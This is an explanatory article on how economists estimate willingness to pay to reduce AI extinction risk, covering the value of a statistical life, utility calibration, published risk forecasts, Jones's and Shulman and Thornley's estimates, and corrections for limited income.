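# Willingness to pay to reduce AI extinction risk: how economists estimate it

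## What is being estimated, and from what

Willingness to pay to reduce AI extinction risk is the most that people would give up for a lower chance that artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone. Economists usually state it as a share of consumption or of gross domestic product (GDP). They can't observe it directly because there is no market for this kind of protection. Instead, they start with what people pay to avoid small, ordinary risks of death, at work or on the road. They then use a model of how good it is to be alive to extend those prices to a risk that covers everybody.

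The question became widely known through *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones found that in most of the cases he considered, it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year to lower the risk, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. His figures are for the United States, where 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) article on the work for Stanford's business school.

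Jones counts only people already alive, so his argument doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. Much earlier writing did emphasize that future, including work by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who stressed the trillions of people who might yet live if humanity survives. Jones credits Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley with also observing that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to reduce the risk of catastrophe without counting far-future generations.

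### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). In general, the VSL is what people pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In this example, that is $1,000 divided by 0.0001.

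Much of the evidence comes from wages. The economist Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019) that American workers earn on average about $1,000 a year more for taking on a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job. This is the amount workers accept to take on a risk, whereas the example above concerns the amount people pay to remove one. The two should be nearly equal for a risk this small, but they diverge for a large risk, because wealth limits how much people can pay but not how much they can demand.

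Researchers also look at what people spend on smoke detectors and car safety options, or ask them in surveys. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), traces the agency's standing figure to 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys.

Alan Krupnick, an economist quoted in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes the VSL as "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit". The name misleads people, because a VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would pay $10 million to escape certain death, or that the government has priced a particular person's life at that amount. The regulations that the EPA assesses typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1% chance of extinction, taken as a single event, is ten times the top of that range, so any estimate for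 AI extends the VSL well beyond the risks for which economists measured it.

The $10 million is a round number. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now comes with a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method has not changed, so the rise reflects only inflation and real income growth. By the department's figures, $10 million has been too low since 2017, so an estimate that starts from it is, if anything, conservative.

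### What a year of life is worth

A price for small risks does not settle how much people would sacrifice to avoid a large one. For that, economists need to know how the loss of consumption compares with the loss of life itself. Jones makes the comparison with a flow utility function, which gives the wellbeing that a person gets from one year alive at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ equals 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c. This term describes how wellbeing changes with consumption, and the curvature γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An additional dollar is worth c^(−γ) units of utility. If consumption doubles, the additional dollar is therefore worth half as much at γ = 1, and a quarter as much at γ = 2. (Some papers, including Jones's of 2025, write θ for γ.)

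The first term, ū, is the intercept. It raises or lowers the utility of every year alive by the same amount, whatever the person consumes. It is needed because the calculation compares living with dying, so death must have a utility level too. Jones (2023) sets that level at zero in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Any other number would work if ū shifted with it, because only the difference between life and death matters. With death at zero, people prefer life only if its utility is positive. But the consumption term is negative when γ is above 1. At γ = 2 and a consumption of 1, it equals −1, so without a positive ū the function would give an ordinary year of life a lower utility than death.

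Most of economics can ignore the intercept, ū, because it cancels when people choose between outcomes in which they are alive. For example, if consumption is measured in multiples of today's average, a person with γ = 2 who starts at c = 1 might face an even chance of consuming 50% more or 50% less. She should regard this gamble as equal to a certain cut of 25%, whether ū is 5 or 500. The blog post *Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value* explains that adding a constant to utility does not change the usual measure of risk aversion, while the value of life depends on where utility reaches zero. Economists can therefore use choices about saving, insurance and investment to estimate γ, but not ū.

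Suppose she can now double her consumption by accepting a 10% chance of death. If she declines, her utility is ū − 1. If she accepts, she has a 90% chance of ū − 0.5 and a 10% chance of zero. She does better to accept if ū is below 5.5 and to decline if it is above. An observer who had seen only her choices about money could not have predicted which she would do.

The VSL supplies the missing information. Consider a small chance ε that a person loses one year of life. Removing it gains her ε × u(c) in expected utility, and paying a small sum p for the removal costs her p × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of an additional dollar. She is indifferent when p/ε = u(c)/u′(c), which is the money value of the year. Dividing by her consumption gives the value of a year of life, v, in multiples of a year's consumption:

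v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reaches the same ratio from the labour market in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his conference comment on Jones's paper. He asks how much a wage must rise with the risk of death to leave a worker no worse off.

An American of about 40 has some 40 years left, so if the VSL is $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000. Dividing that by consumption per person in the United States, which was about $56,000 in 2023, gives a v of about 4.5. The 2025 paper implies the same ratio, since Jones values the whole remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, and 180 divided by 40 is 4.5. *The A.I. Dilemma* also values a year at $250,000, but its v is about 6 because it uses a lower figure for consumption, around $40,000.

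Neither number is exact. Dividing by 40 gives every future year the same weight as the present one. If people discount the future by 1% a year, 40 years count as about 33, so each year must be worth about $300,000 to total $10 million, and v rises to about 5.4. The choice of VSL matters as much. The Department of Transportation's value for 2023, $13.2 million, gives a v of 5.9 with the 2023 consumption figure. A range from 4.5 to 6 therefore covers most of the values of v that official American figures imply.

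When consumption is 1, the intercept is ū = v + 1/(γ−1) if γ is above 1, and ū = v in the logarithmic case.

| Curvature γ | Intercept ū if v = 4.5 | Intercept ū if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, the intercept is also the upper limit on utility, because the negative consumption term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. At γ = 2 and v = 4.5, a year of life today yields 4.5 units of utility. Unlimited consumption would raise that to 5.5, a gain of 22%, whereas death would take away all 4.5. This asymmetry is the main reason models of this type imply a large willingness to pay for safety. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, by Robert Hall and Jones, had earlier used similar reasoning to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. Their draft *The Value of Life and Health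 Spending* argued that further consumption brings less and less utility, whereas a further year of life brings as much as the year before.

The size of γ is unsettled, and the evidence conflicts. Jones treats values of 1 and above as the relevant ones because macroeconomists commonly use them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 and also prefer those above 1, which they say most estimates of individual risk aversion support. Lashkari instead compares the model with studies of how the VSL varies with income. In those studies, a person with 10% more income pays roughly 5 to 10% more for the same safety, which would put γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. With γ = 2 and v = 4.5, the model implies that the person would pay about 22% more. The VSL fixes the value of a year at today's average consumption, whatever γ is, but it is a much less reliable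 guide to that value when consumption is far from the average, as it would be if people gave up a large part of their income.

Growiec and Prettner fix the level of utility without using the VSL. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum, so living at subsistence is no better or worse than being dead, and living above it is better. Jones's calibration also implies a consumption level at which a person is indifferent between life and death. With v = 4.5 and logarithmic utility, that level is near $600 a year, which is not far from literal subsistence, but at γ = 2 it is about $10,000. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so a function fitted to the average American should not be used to value the lives of the world's poor.

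### Extinction as everyone's death at once

To apply these numbers to AI, Jones treats extinction as the simultaneous death of everyone now alive. A self-interested person loses as much from a 1% chance of dying with all of humanity as from a 1% chance of dying alone. In slides from August 2025, Jones remarks that people die of cancer or die of AI, and that only the total risk matters. On this view, extinction needs no special theory, and the country's willingness to pay is the sum of what its residents would pay for their own survival.

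Lashkari questioned whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of all individuals, and there are reasons to think that treating them as equivalent leaves something out. The EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves, and a measure against extinction protects everyone they know. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary argument. A family or a species can recover from the death of one member through reproduction, but not from the death of all its members at once, so humanity may have reason to be more averse to a shared risk than individuals are to separate risks of the same size. They also warn that the standard utility function uses one parameter for both people's wish to smooth consumption over time and humanity's readiness to gamble with its existence, and that nobody has shown these to be the same thing. The first two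 considerations would raise the estimate above the sum of private values, while the third could raise or lower it.

The equation also limits the estimates to deaths. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power as disasters that AI might cause without killing anyone, but a VSL does not measure those harms.

### Willingness to pay, worthwhile spending and acceptable risk

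Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier example, who would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, face that risk from an old bridge. Together they would pay $10 million to remove it. An engineer tells them that a $2 million repair would remove half the risk and that nothing would remove the rest. The repair is worth $5 million to them, so they should spend $2 million and stop. If the same repair cost $6 million, they should spend nothing. Their willingness to pay to remove the whole risk is $10 million in both cases, because it depends on how much they value their lives, not on what a repair would achieve or cost.

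The amount worth spending on AI risk differs from willingness to pay. It depends on how much risk a given amount of money removes, and it can never exceed what people would pay for the reduction they actually get. In his slides, Jones first derives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk, then adds that the calculation is incomplete until one knows how effective mitigation is. The headline figure of 1% of GDP is an estimate of worthwhile spending. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, even though the simulated people valued their lives highly, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It helps to check which of the two quantities a large number in this literature refers to, since $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person and the spending Jones recommends is far less.

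In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the source of the framework of flow utility, intercept and v, Jones instead examined how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year of use and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. He showed that society should keep using it until v reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, here 10. Starting from v = 6, logarithmic utility implies 40 years of use and about a one in three chance of extinction, while γ = 2 implies four and a half years and a 4% chance.

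Accepting a one-in-three risk in the 2023 paper is consistent with spending 1% of GDP on safety in the 2025 paper, because the two papers model different choices. In 2023 the choice was whether to use a dangerous technology at all, with a fixed risk per year of use. In 2025 Jones assumed that people will develop AI in any case and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. A higher value of life lowers the risk worth accepting and raises the amount worth paying. The one-in-three figure also depends on logarithmic utility, whereas the later paper uses a curvature of 2.

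The subject here is willingness to pay and worthwhile spending, not acceptable risk. Lashkari questions whether these can be separated cleanly in practice, pointing out that most of the mitigation proposals that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made in 2024 would affect how AI develops. A pause, for example, would sacrifice growth more than public money, so judging it requires knowing what that growth is worth, which is the topic of the earlier paper. The separation works better for safety research or defences against engineered viruses, which cost money but allow growth from AI to continue.

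## The first estimate: value of life times population times risk

The simplest estimate of willingness to pay multiplies three numbers: the value of a statistical life, the number of people at risk, and the fall in each person's risk of death. The product, called the linear figure, doubles whenever the risk doubles and does not account for how much money people have. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk comes from this method.

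The calculation requires assumptions about how large the risk is, when it would occur, whose lives count, who pays, and over how many years. The size of the risk affects the estimate most, because reasonable values of a statistical life differ by a factor of about two, while forecasts of the risk over the next decade differ by a factor of twenty or more.

### The risk and its time span

The calculation needs the probability that a given person will die because of AI within a stated period. Published forecasts rarely give exactly that. Many don't specify a period, and some include outcomes that most people would survive.

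Jones relied on a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of their question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was also 5% in a version that asked about the probability within 100 years.

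Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). About 15% of the researchers she contacted took part. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, so an excess of worried respondents does not explain the 5%. But she does not regard the forecasts as reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She also discusses whether people unused to probabilities might say 5% when they mean something far smaller. If a respondent who says 5% would on reflection say 0.01%, an estimate proportional to the risk is 500 times too high when based on the first answer.

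The 5% figure is a poor input as it stands because the question includes disempowerment, which people might survive, while the VSL is a price for avoiding death. The question also covers a whole century. Spread evenly, a 5% risk over the century is about 0.5% per decade. Jones uses a baseline of 1% for the next decade or so, about twice that, and calls his range of 0 to 2% relatively conservative. His baseline agrees with the 5% median only if about a fifth of the century's risk falls in the next ten years.

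Some prominent researchers now put the risk much higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives estimates of 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but that includes outcomes other than extinction. The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes no percentage from him.

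These are personal judgements from people who chose to speak publicly. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, and that his 10% refers to a future without proper safeguards. That is close to the risk an economist wants to measure, because willingness to pay for protection depends on the risk people would face without it. A forecast that already assumes a large safety effort would understate that risk.

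Forecasting panels give lower numbers. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. Such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it, so a 1% forecast means that a given person has between a 0.1% and 1% chance of dying in one.

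The choice of respondents can affect the risk estimate more than any other factor. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the researcher survey, and their mean answer before the discussion was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between the audience and the researchers to self-selection. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the researchers' question. Such models learn largely from human writing, so their 10% is hardly independent evidence.

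For forecasts with a deadline, the table shows a rate per decade, which assumes the risk is spread evenly over the period.

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability and period | Even rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress (median) | AI kills more than 10% of people | 1% by 2050 | 0.4% |
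| Forecasting Research Institute experts, rapid progress (median) | AI kills more than 10% of people | 5% by 2050 | 2.1% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% within a decade | Over 10% |
| Jones's baseline | Everyone's death | 1% within a decade or so | 1% |

A baseline of 1% is therefore defensible, but it is neither a consensus nor a lower limit. The linear estimate is proportional to the risk, so a reader who prefers 0.1% can divide the results below by ten, and one who prefers 10% can multiply them by ten.

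The date of the risk also affects how much people stand to lose. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would lose all 40 in a catastrophe today, but only 30 in one ten years from now. Jones therefore lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million for a risk ten years away. Discounting by 1% a year reduces it further, to about $6.8 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption. At that value, removing a 1% risk is worth $68,000 per person. The usual $100,000 figure leaves out both adjustments, so strictly it applies only to a risk that people face now.

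### Whose lives count and whose money pays

Most estimates count American lives and American money. It makes sense to pair them because a VSL derived from American wages indicates only what Americans would pay to protect themselves.

If the calculation is extended to the whole world, with about 8 billion people at $10 million each, eliminating a 1% risk would be worth $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Most of those people could never pay their share, so the total is not a willingness to pay. It might still express how much their lives matter, but that is a moral valuation and needs its own argument.

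An estimate expressed as a share of income is easier to apply to other countries than one expressed in dollars. If the VSL were the same multiple of local income in every country, the linear figure would be the same share of income everywhere. If the VSL rises less than in proportion to income, as some of the studies Lashkari cited suggest, people in poorer countries would give up a larger share of their income than Americans, but much less money.

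A programme that lowers the risk of extinction also protects people outside the country that funds it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an estimate based on American lives leaves out most of the people an American programme would protect. Leaving them out is correct when a government wants to know what its own citizens should pay, but it makes the estimate too low for a group of governments sharing the cost.

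### The sum for the United States

About 340 million people live in the United States. With a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk, the linear figure is:

340 million × $10 million × 0.01 = $34 trillion

The country's willingness to pay is slightly more than its annual GDP of about $31 trillion. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of life, $14.2 million, would raise the total to about $48 trillion.

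The same sum can be stated in several ways, which can look like different findings. Divided among 340 million people, $34 trillion is $100,000 each. Jones compares this with GDP per person of around $85,000, which makes it 118% of a year's GDP. The more recent $31 trillion figure for total GDP implies about $91,000 per person, which makes the same $100,000 about 110% of a year's GDP. It is also 179% of consumption per person, which is $56,000.

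GDP is larger than consumption because it also includes investment and government purchases. On these figures, a sum is about one and a half times as large a share of consumption as of GDP. Jones's model treats the two as the same, although he derives its value of a life from consumption. Converting one of his percentages into dollars therefore requires knowing which total it applies to.

The payment period changes the number most. The $100,000 is a price for protecting the rest of a person's life, while income arrives each year. Spread evenly over ten years, it is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person and 18% of consumption. Over twenty years, it is about 6% of GDP per person a year. Jones rounds these to an annual investment of 5 to 10% of income. The same willingness to pay can therefore be reported as more than 100% of GDP or as 5% of GDP a year.

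Spreading the payments matters because the world as a whole cannot borrow. One person with a bill for $100,000 might borrow the money and repay it out of later income. A whole country can do this only by borrowing abroad, and the world cannot do it at all, because the workers and equipment for this year's safety effort must come from this year's economy. Dividing $100,000 by ten slightly understates the annual payment. If people discount the future by 1% a year, ten annual payments must each be about $10,500, or nearly 19% of today's consumption, to equal $100,000 now. But a fixed payment becomes a smaller share of income as people get richer.

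### Posner and Matheny

Economists and lawyers made calculations of this kind before AI was the main concern. Jones credits Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, and Jason Matheny with using the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks.

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that might end humanity, including some with minute probabilities. A particle accelerator accident is a well-known example. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would destroy the planet, and argues that the usual legal test for a preliminary injunction begins to fail when the alleged harm is so large. The result in such cases depends on multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny and disputed probability.

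For minute risks, Posner used a lower value of life than the standard one. This has some support in everyday behaviour, since people often ignore a one-in-a-million hazard. But it is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the VSL. In that theory, the payment is proportional to the risk when risks are small, so the value per life should approach a constant as the risk shrinks.

Using a lower value of life for very small risks also makes the answer depend on how the same protection is divided up. Suppose 10,000 separate measures each lower a person's risk of death by one in a million, so that together they remove a 1% risk. At $10 million per statistical life, each measure is worth $10 to her, and all of them are worth $100,000. If an analyst uses $1 million because each risk is very small, each measure is worth $1 and the total falls to $10,000 for the same protection. This matters for AI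 even if the total risk is large, because a single research programme may lower it by only a few chances in a million. An analyst who uses the lower value for each programme could reject every one while agreeing that the whole set is worth funding.

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of saving a year of life with the thresholds that governments already use for other programmes. The result depends heavily on whether the analysis counts years lived by future generations, as Matheny's did. Shulman and Thornley object to combining these thresholds with a count of future lives, because the thresholds come from decisions about people now alive. They argue that a government that counted future people and funded every programme that met the thresholds would spend more than most of its citizens could accept.

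### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Shulman and Thornley give the most complete linear estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They study nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley mainly use figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and, from a later interview, 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill a given American with a probability of at least five in nine. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a risk of about 1% over the next decade. They still put the average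 American's risk at about 1% after allowing for people who will die of something else first.

They call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Their figure of 41,000 road deaths a year implies a ratio closer to eight, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The assumption that the risk is constant from year to year matters more, and they acknowledge doubts about it. The most dangerous period for AI and pandemics might be more than ten years away, although people might be better prepared by then.

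Next they list measures that the US government could take, such as developing vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, strengthening arms control, and funding research on AI safety and governance. They estimate the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and the effect as a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points in the risk of global catastrophe. The benefit then follows in four steps:

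1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, its present value is $646 billion.

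The programme therefore returns at least $1.60 for each dollar spent. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Several of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable. The benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with the department's central value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate. They also leave out the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent and all benefits to people in other countries. Benefits abroad could justify joint action. In their example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and removes 0.1 percentage points of risk is too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split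 the cost.

Health economists often value a year of life in good health instead of a whole life, which can give a lower estimate. At $100,000 per year, the benefit of the 0.1-point cut is about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be half that, less than the cost of the programme as a whole. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower benchmark has no principled basis and has never kept up with inflation and income growth.

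The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that match present knowledge, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call that a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about the separate measures. On their cautious valuation, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the decade's total, so a sceptic has to argue that it would achieve less than that.

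Most of the detailed budget of about $320 billion goes to biological defence, and AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, so this is not mainly an estimate for AI. At the same cautious valuation, spending $10 billion on the AI measures alone would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is a far easier test than the one for the whole programme. The change in risk is also small enough that Posner's lower value of life would matter.

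Shulman and Thornley use the calculation as an alternative to the longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might yet live. They see two problems with presenting that argument to a democratic government. Many citizens reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also require extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate.

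Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids both problems because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it seldom justifies making them pay much more than the protection is worth to them. It still justifies far more spending than governments undertake, because the possible deaths of billions of people alive today are enough to warrant it. The argument assumes only that these people's lives have the value that governments already give them in transport and environmental policy, and that the proposed measures work at least a little. People who believe that future generations matter can accept it too.

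### When the linear figure can be trusted

The linear figure treats every dollar a person gives up as equally valuable to her. This is nearly true for small payments. With a curvature of 2, after giving up 1% of her consumption, she values another dollar about 2% more than before. After giving up 18%, she values it almost 50% more, and after giving up half, four times as much. Because the linear figure leaves out this increase, it overstates what she would pay, and the error grows with the payment.

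The reliability of this estimate depends on the payment period as well as the risk. The following table uses a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year.

| Risk removed | Linear figure per person | Share of one year's consumption | Share of consumption each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 179% | 18% |
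| 5% | $500,000 | 893% | 89% |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | 1,786% | 179% |

Spread over ten years, the linear estimate of what people would pay to avoid a 0.1% risk is less than 2% of their consumption, which is small enough for the estimate to be a good approximation. For a 1% risk, people could still pay the estimated amount, but it significantly overstates what they would be willing to pay. For a 10% risk, near the level that Hubinger and Hinton have in mind, the estimate exceeds everything people consume in those ten years.

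The clearest sign that the method has failed is an estimate larger than income. Willingness to pay can't exceed ability to pay, so people would not pay 179% of consumption. If they have one year to pay, the linear estimate exceeds their total consumption once the risk is above 0.56%. If they have ten years, the threshold is 5.6%. Even a person with 40 years left will consume only about $2.2 million, which the linear estimate exceeds once the risk is above about 22%.

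Despite this failure, the linear figure is still useful for judging a particular programme. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about $1,200 per American, or 2% of one year's consumption if everyone paid at once. Because the payment is small, the linear method accurately measures what people sacrifice, and comparing that cost with the linear value of the risk removed is a sound test even when the value is large. The mistake is to treat the value itself as the amount people would actually pay. Estimating that amount for a risk of 1% or more requires a calculation in which each further dollar is harder to give up and no one can pay more than they have.

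## Correcting for diminishing returns and limited income

The flow utility function gives a person's wellbeing at any level of consumption, including levels far below her present one. An economist can use it to find the lower level at which life without the risk would be as good for her as life at her present level with the risk. Her willingness to pay is the difference between the two levels, as a share of her present consumption.

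### Payments that last a lifetime

Suppose a person who consumes c every year faces an immediate probability δ of death. She can remove it by giving up a share λ of her consumption in every year she has left. If she pays, each of those years yields u((1−λ)c). If she refuses, she has a probability of 1−δ of living on at u(c) a year, and otherwise gets zero, the utility of death. The most she would pay is the share that makes the two equally good:

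u((1−λ)c) = (1−δ)u(c)

The number of years left multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. The calculation assumes constant consumption, so it leaves out any growth AI may bring.

If c is 1, then u(c) equals v, the value of a year of life. With logarithmic utility the equation becomes v + log(1−λ) = (1−δ)v. At γ = 2, where the intercept is v + 1, it becomes v + 1 − 1/(1−λ) = (1−δ)v. Solving for the share gives:

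λ = 1 − exp(−δv) when γ = 1

λ = δv/(1 + δv) when γ = 2

The product δv is the linear figure as a share of consumption. With v = 6, a 1% chance of losing the rest of her life is as bad for her as losing 6% of her consumption each year, if every dollar is worth the same to her. The formulas convert this figure into the amount she would pay.

| Risk removed | Linear figure | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
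| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 99.8% | 86% |

For example, when γ = 2, a year of life at today's consumption yields 6 units of utility, and a 10% chance of death lowers the expected amount to 5.4. A safe year at 62.5% of today's consumption also yields 5.4, so a person would give up at most 37.5% of their consumption to eliminate the risk.

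The shares level off because each further dollar given up reduces utility more than the one before. At γ = 2, cutting consumption from 100% to 90% of today's level lowers utility by 0.11 units. Cutting it from 50% to 40% lowers utility by 0.5 units, and from 20% to 10% by 5 units, nearly as much as a year of life is worth. The loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no risk, however large, is worth paying 100% to avoid.

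The bottom row shows the most an average American would pay to avoid certain death. Paying that much would leave her with just enough consumption to be indifferent between living and dying. With v = 6, that level is about $8,000 a year at γ = 2 and $140 a year with logarithmic utility. Nobody in the United States could live on $140 a year, so the logarithmic figures for very large risks are better read as "nearly everything" than as estimates.

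The linear figure has no such limit. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) note that at standard values of a statistical life, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years.

Willingness to pay is guaranteed to stay below 100% of consumption only if γ is at least 1. Lashkari's reading of the evidence on income and the VSL put γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. At γ = 0.5, a person would give up all her consumption to avoid any risk above one in three, so an analyst would have to impose the budget limit separately. For a 1% risk, the same γ gives 5.9%, close to the other answers.

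For curvatures other than 1, the general formula is:

λ = 1 − [1 + (γ−1)δv]^(−1/(γ−1))

As a rule of thumb, a small linear figure is too high by a proportion of roughly γ/2 times the figure itself. A linear figure of 6% is too high by about 3% of its value with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and by about 6% at γ = 2. The risk from AI is too uncertain for an error of that size to matter.

### Payments over a few years

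The table's shares for small risks look modest partly because the person pays for the rest of her life. AI safety has to be funded before the danger arrives, so the payment period is usually much shorter than a lifetime.

If she pays for T years, the utility she loses over those years must equal the utility she expects to save. At Jones's value of 180 years of consumption for a remaining life, removing a risk δ saves the equivalent of 180δ years. The two formulas keep their shape, with 180δ/T in place of δv. (The 180 years imply a v of 4.5, so the results for long periods are somewhat lower than those above.) For a 1% risk:

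| Payment period | Linear figure, per year | γ = 1, per year | γ = 2, per year | Total paid at γ = 2, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 180% | 83% | 64% | 0.64 |
| 5 years | 36% | 30% | 26% | 1.32 |
| 10 years | 18% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 1.53 |
| 20 years | 9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 1.65 |
| 40 years | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 1.72 |

Spreading the payment over more years lowers the share she gives up each year but raises the total she is willing to pay. At γ = 2 and consumption of $56,000, she would pay $36,000 in a single year, about $85,000 over ten years, or about $96,000 over forty. Jones's $100,000 for a 1% risk is therefore about right as a total paid over decades, but nearly three times too high as a one-year payment.

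The formula depends only on the ratio of the risk to the payment period, so people would give up the same share of their annual consumption to eliminate a 10% risk by paying for ten years as to eliminate a 1% risk by paying for one. That share is between 64% and 83%. The choice of curvature makes a large difference for someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of the risk, because it determines whether people would keep 36% or 17% of their consumption for the next ten years.

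When payment to avoid a 1% risk is spread over ten years, the curvature of utility (γ) makes little difference. Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 lowers the annual payment by about one percentage point of consumption. At γ = 2, replacing the $10 million VSL with the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million for 2023 raises the payment from 15.3% to 19%. Timing matters about as much. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the life at stake is worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, and the payment falls to about 11%.

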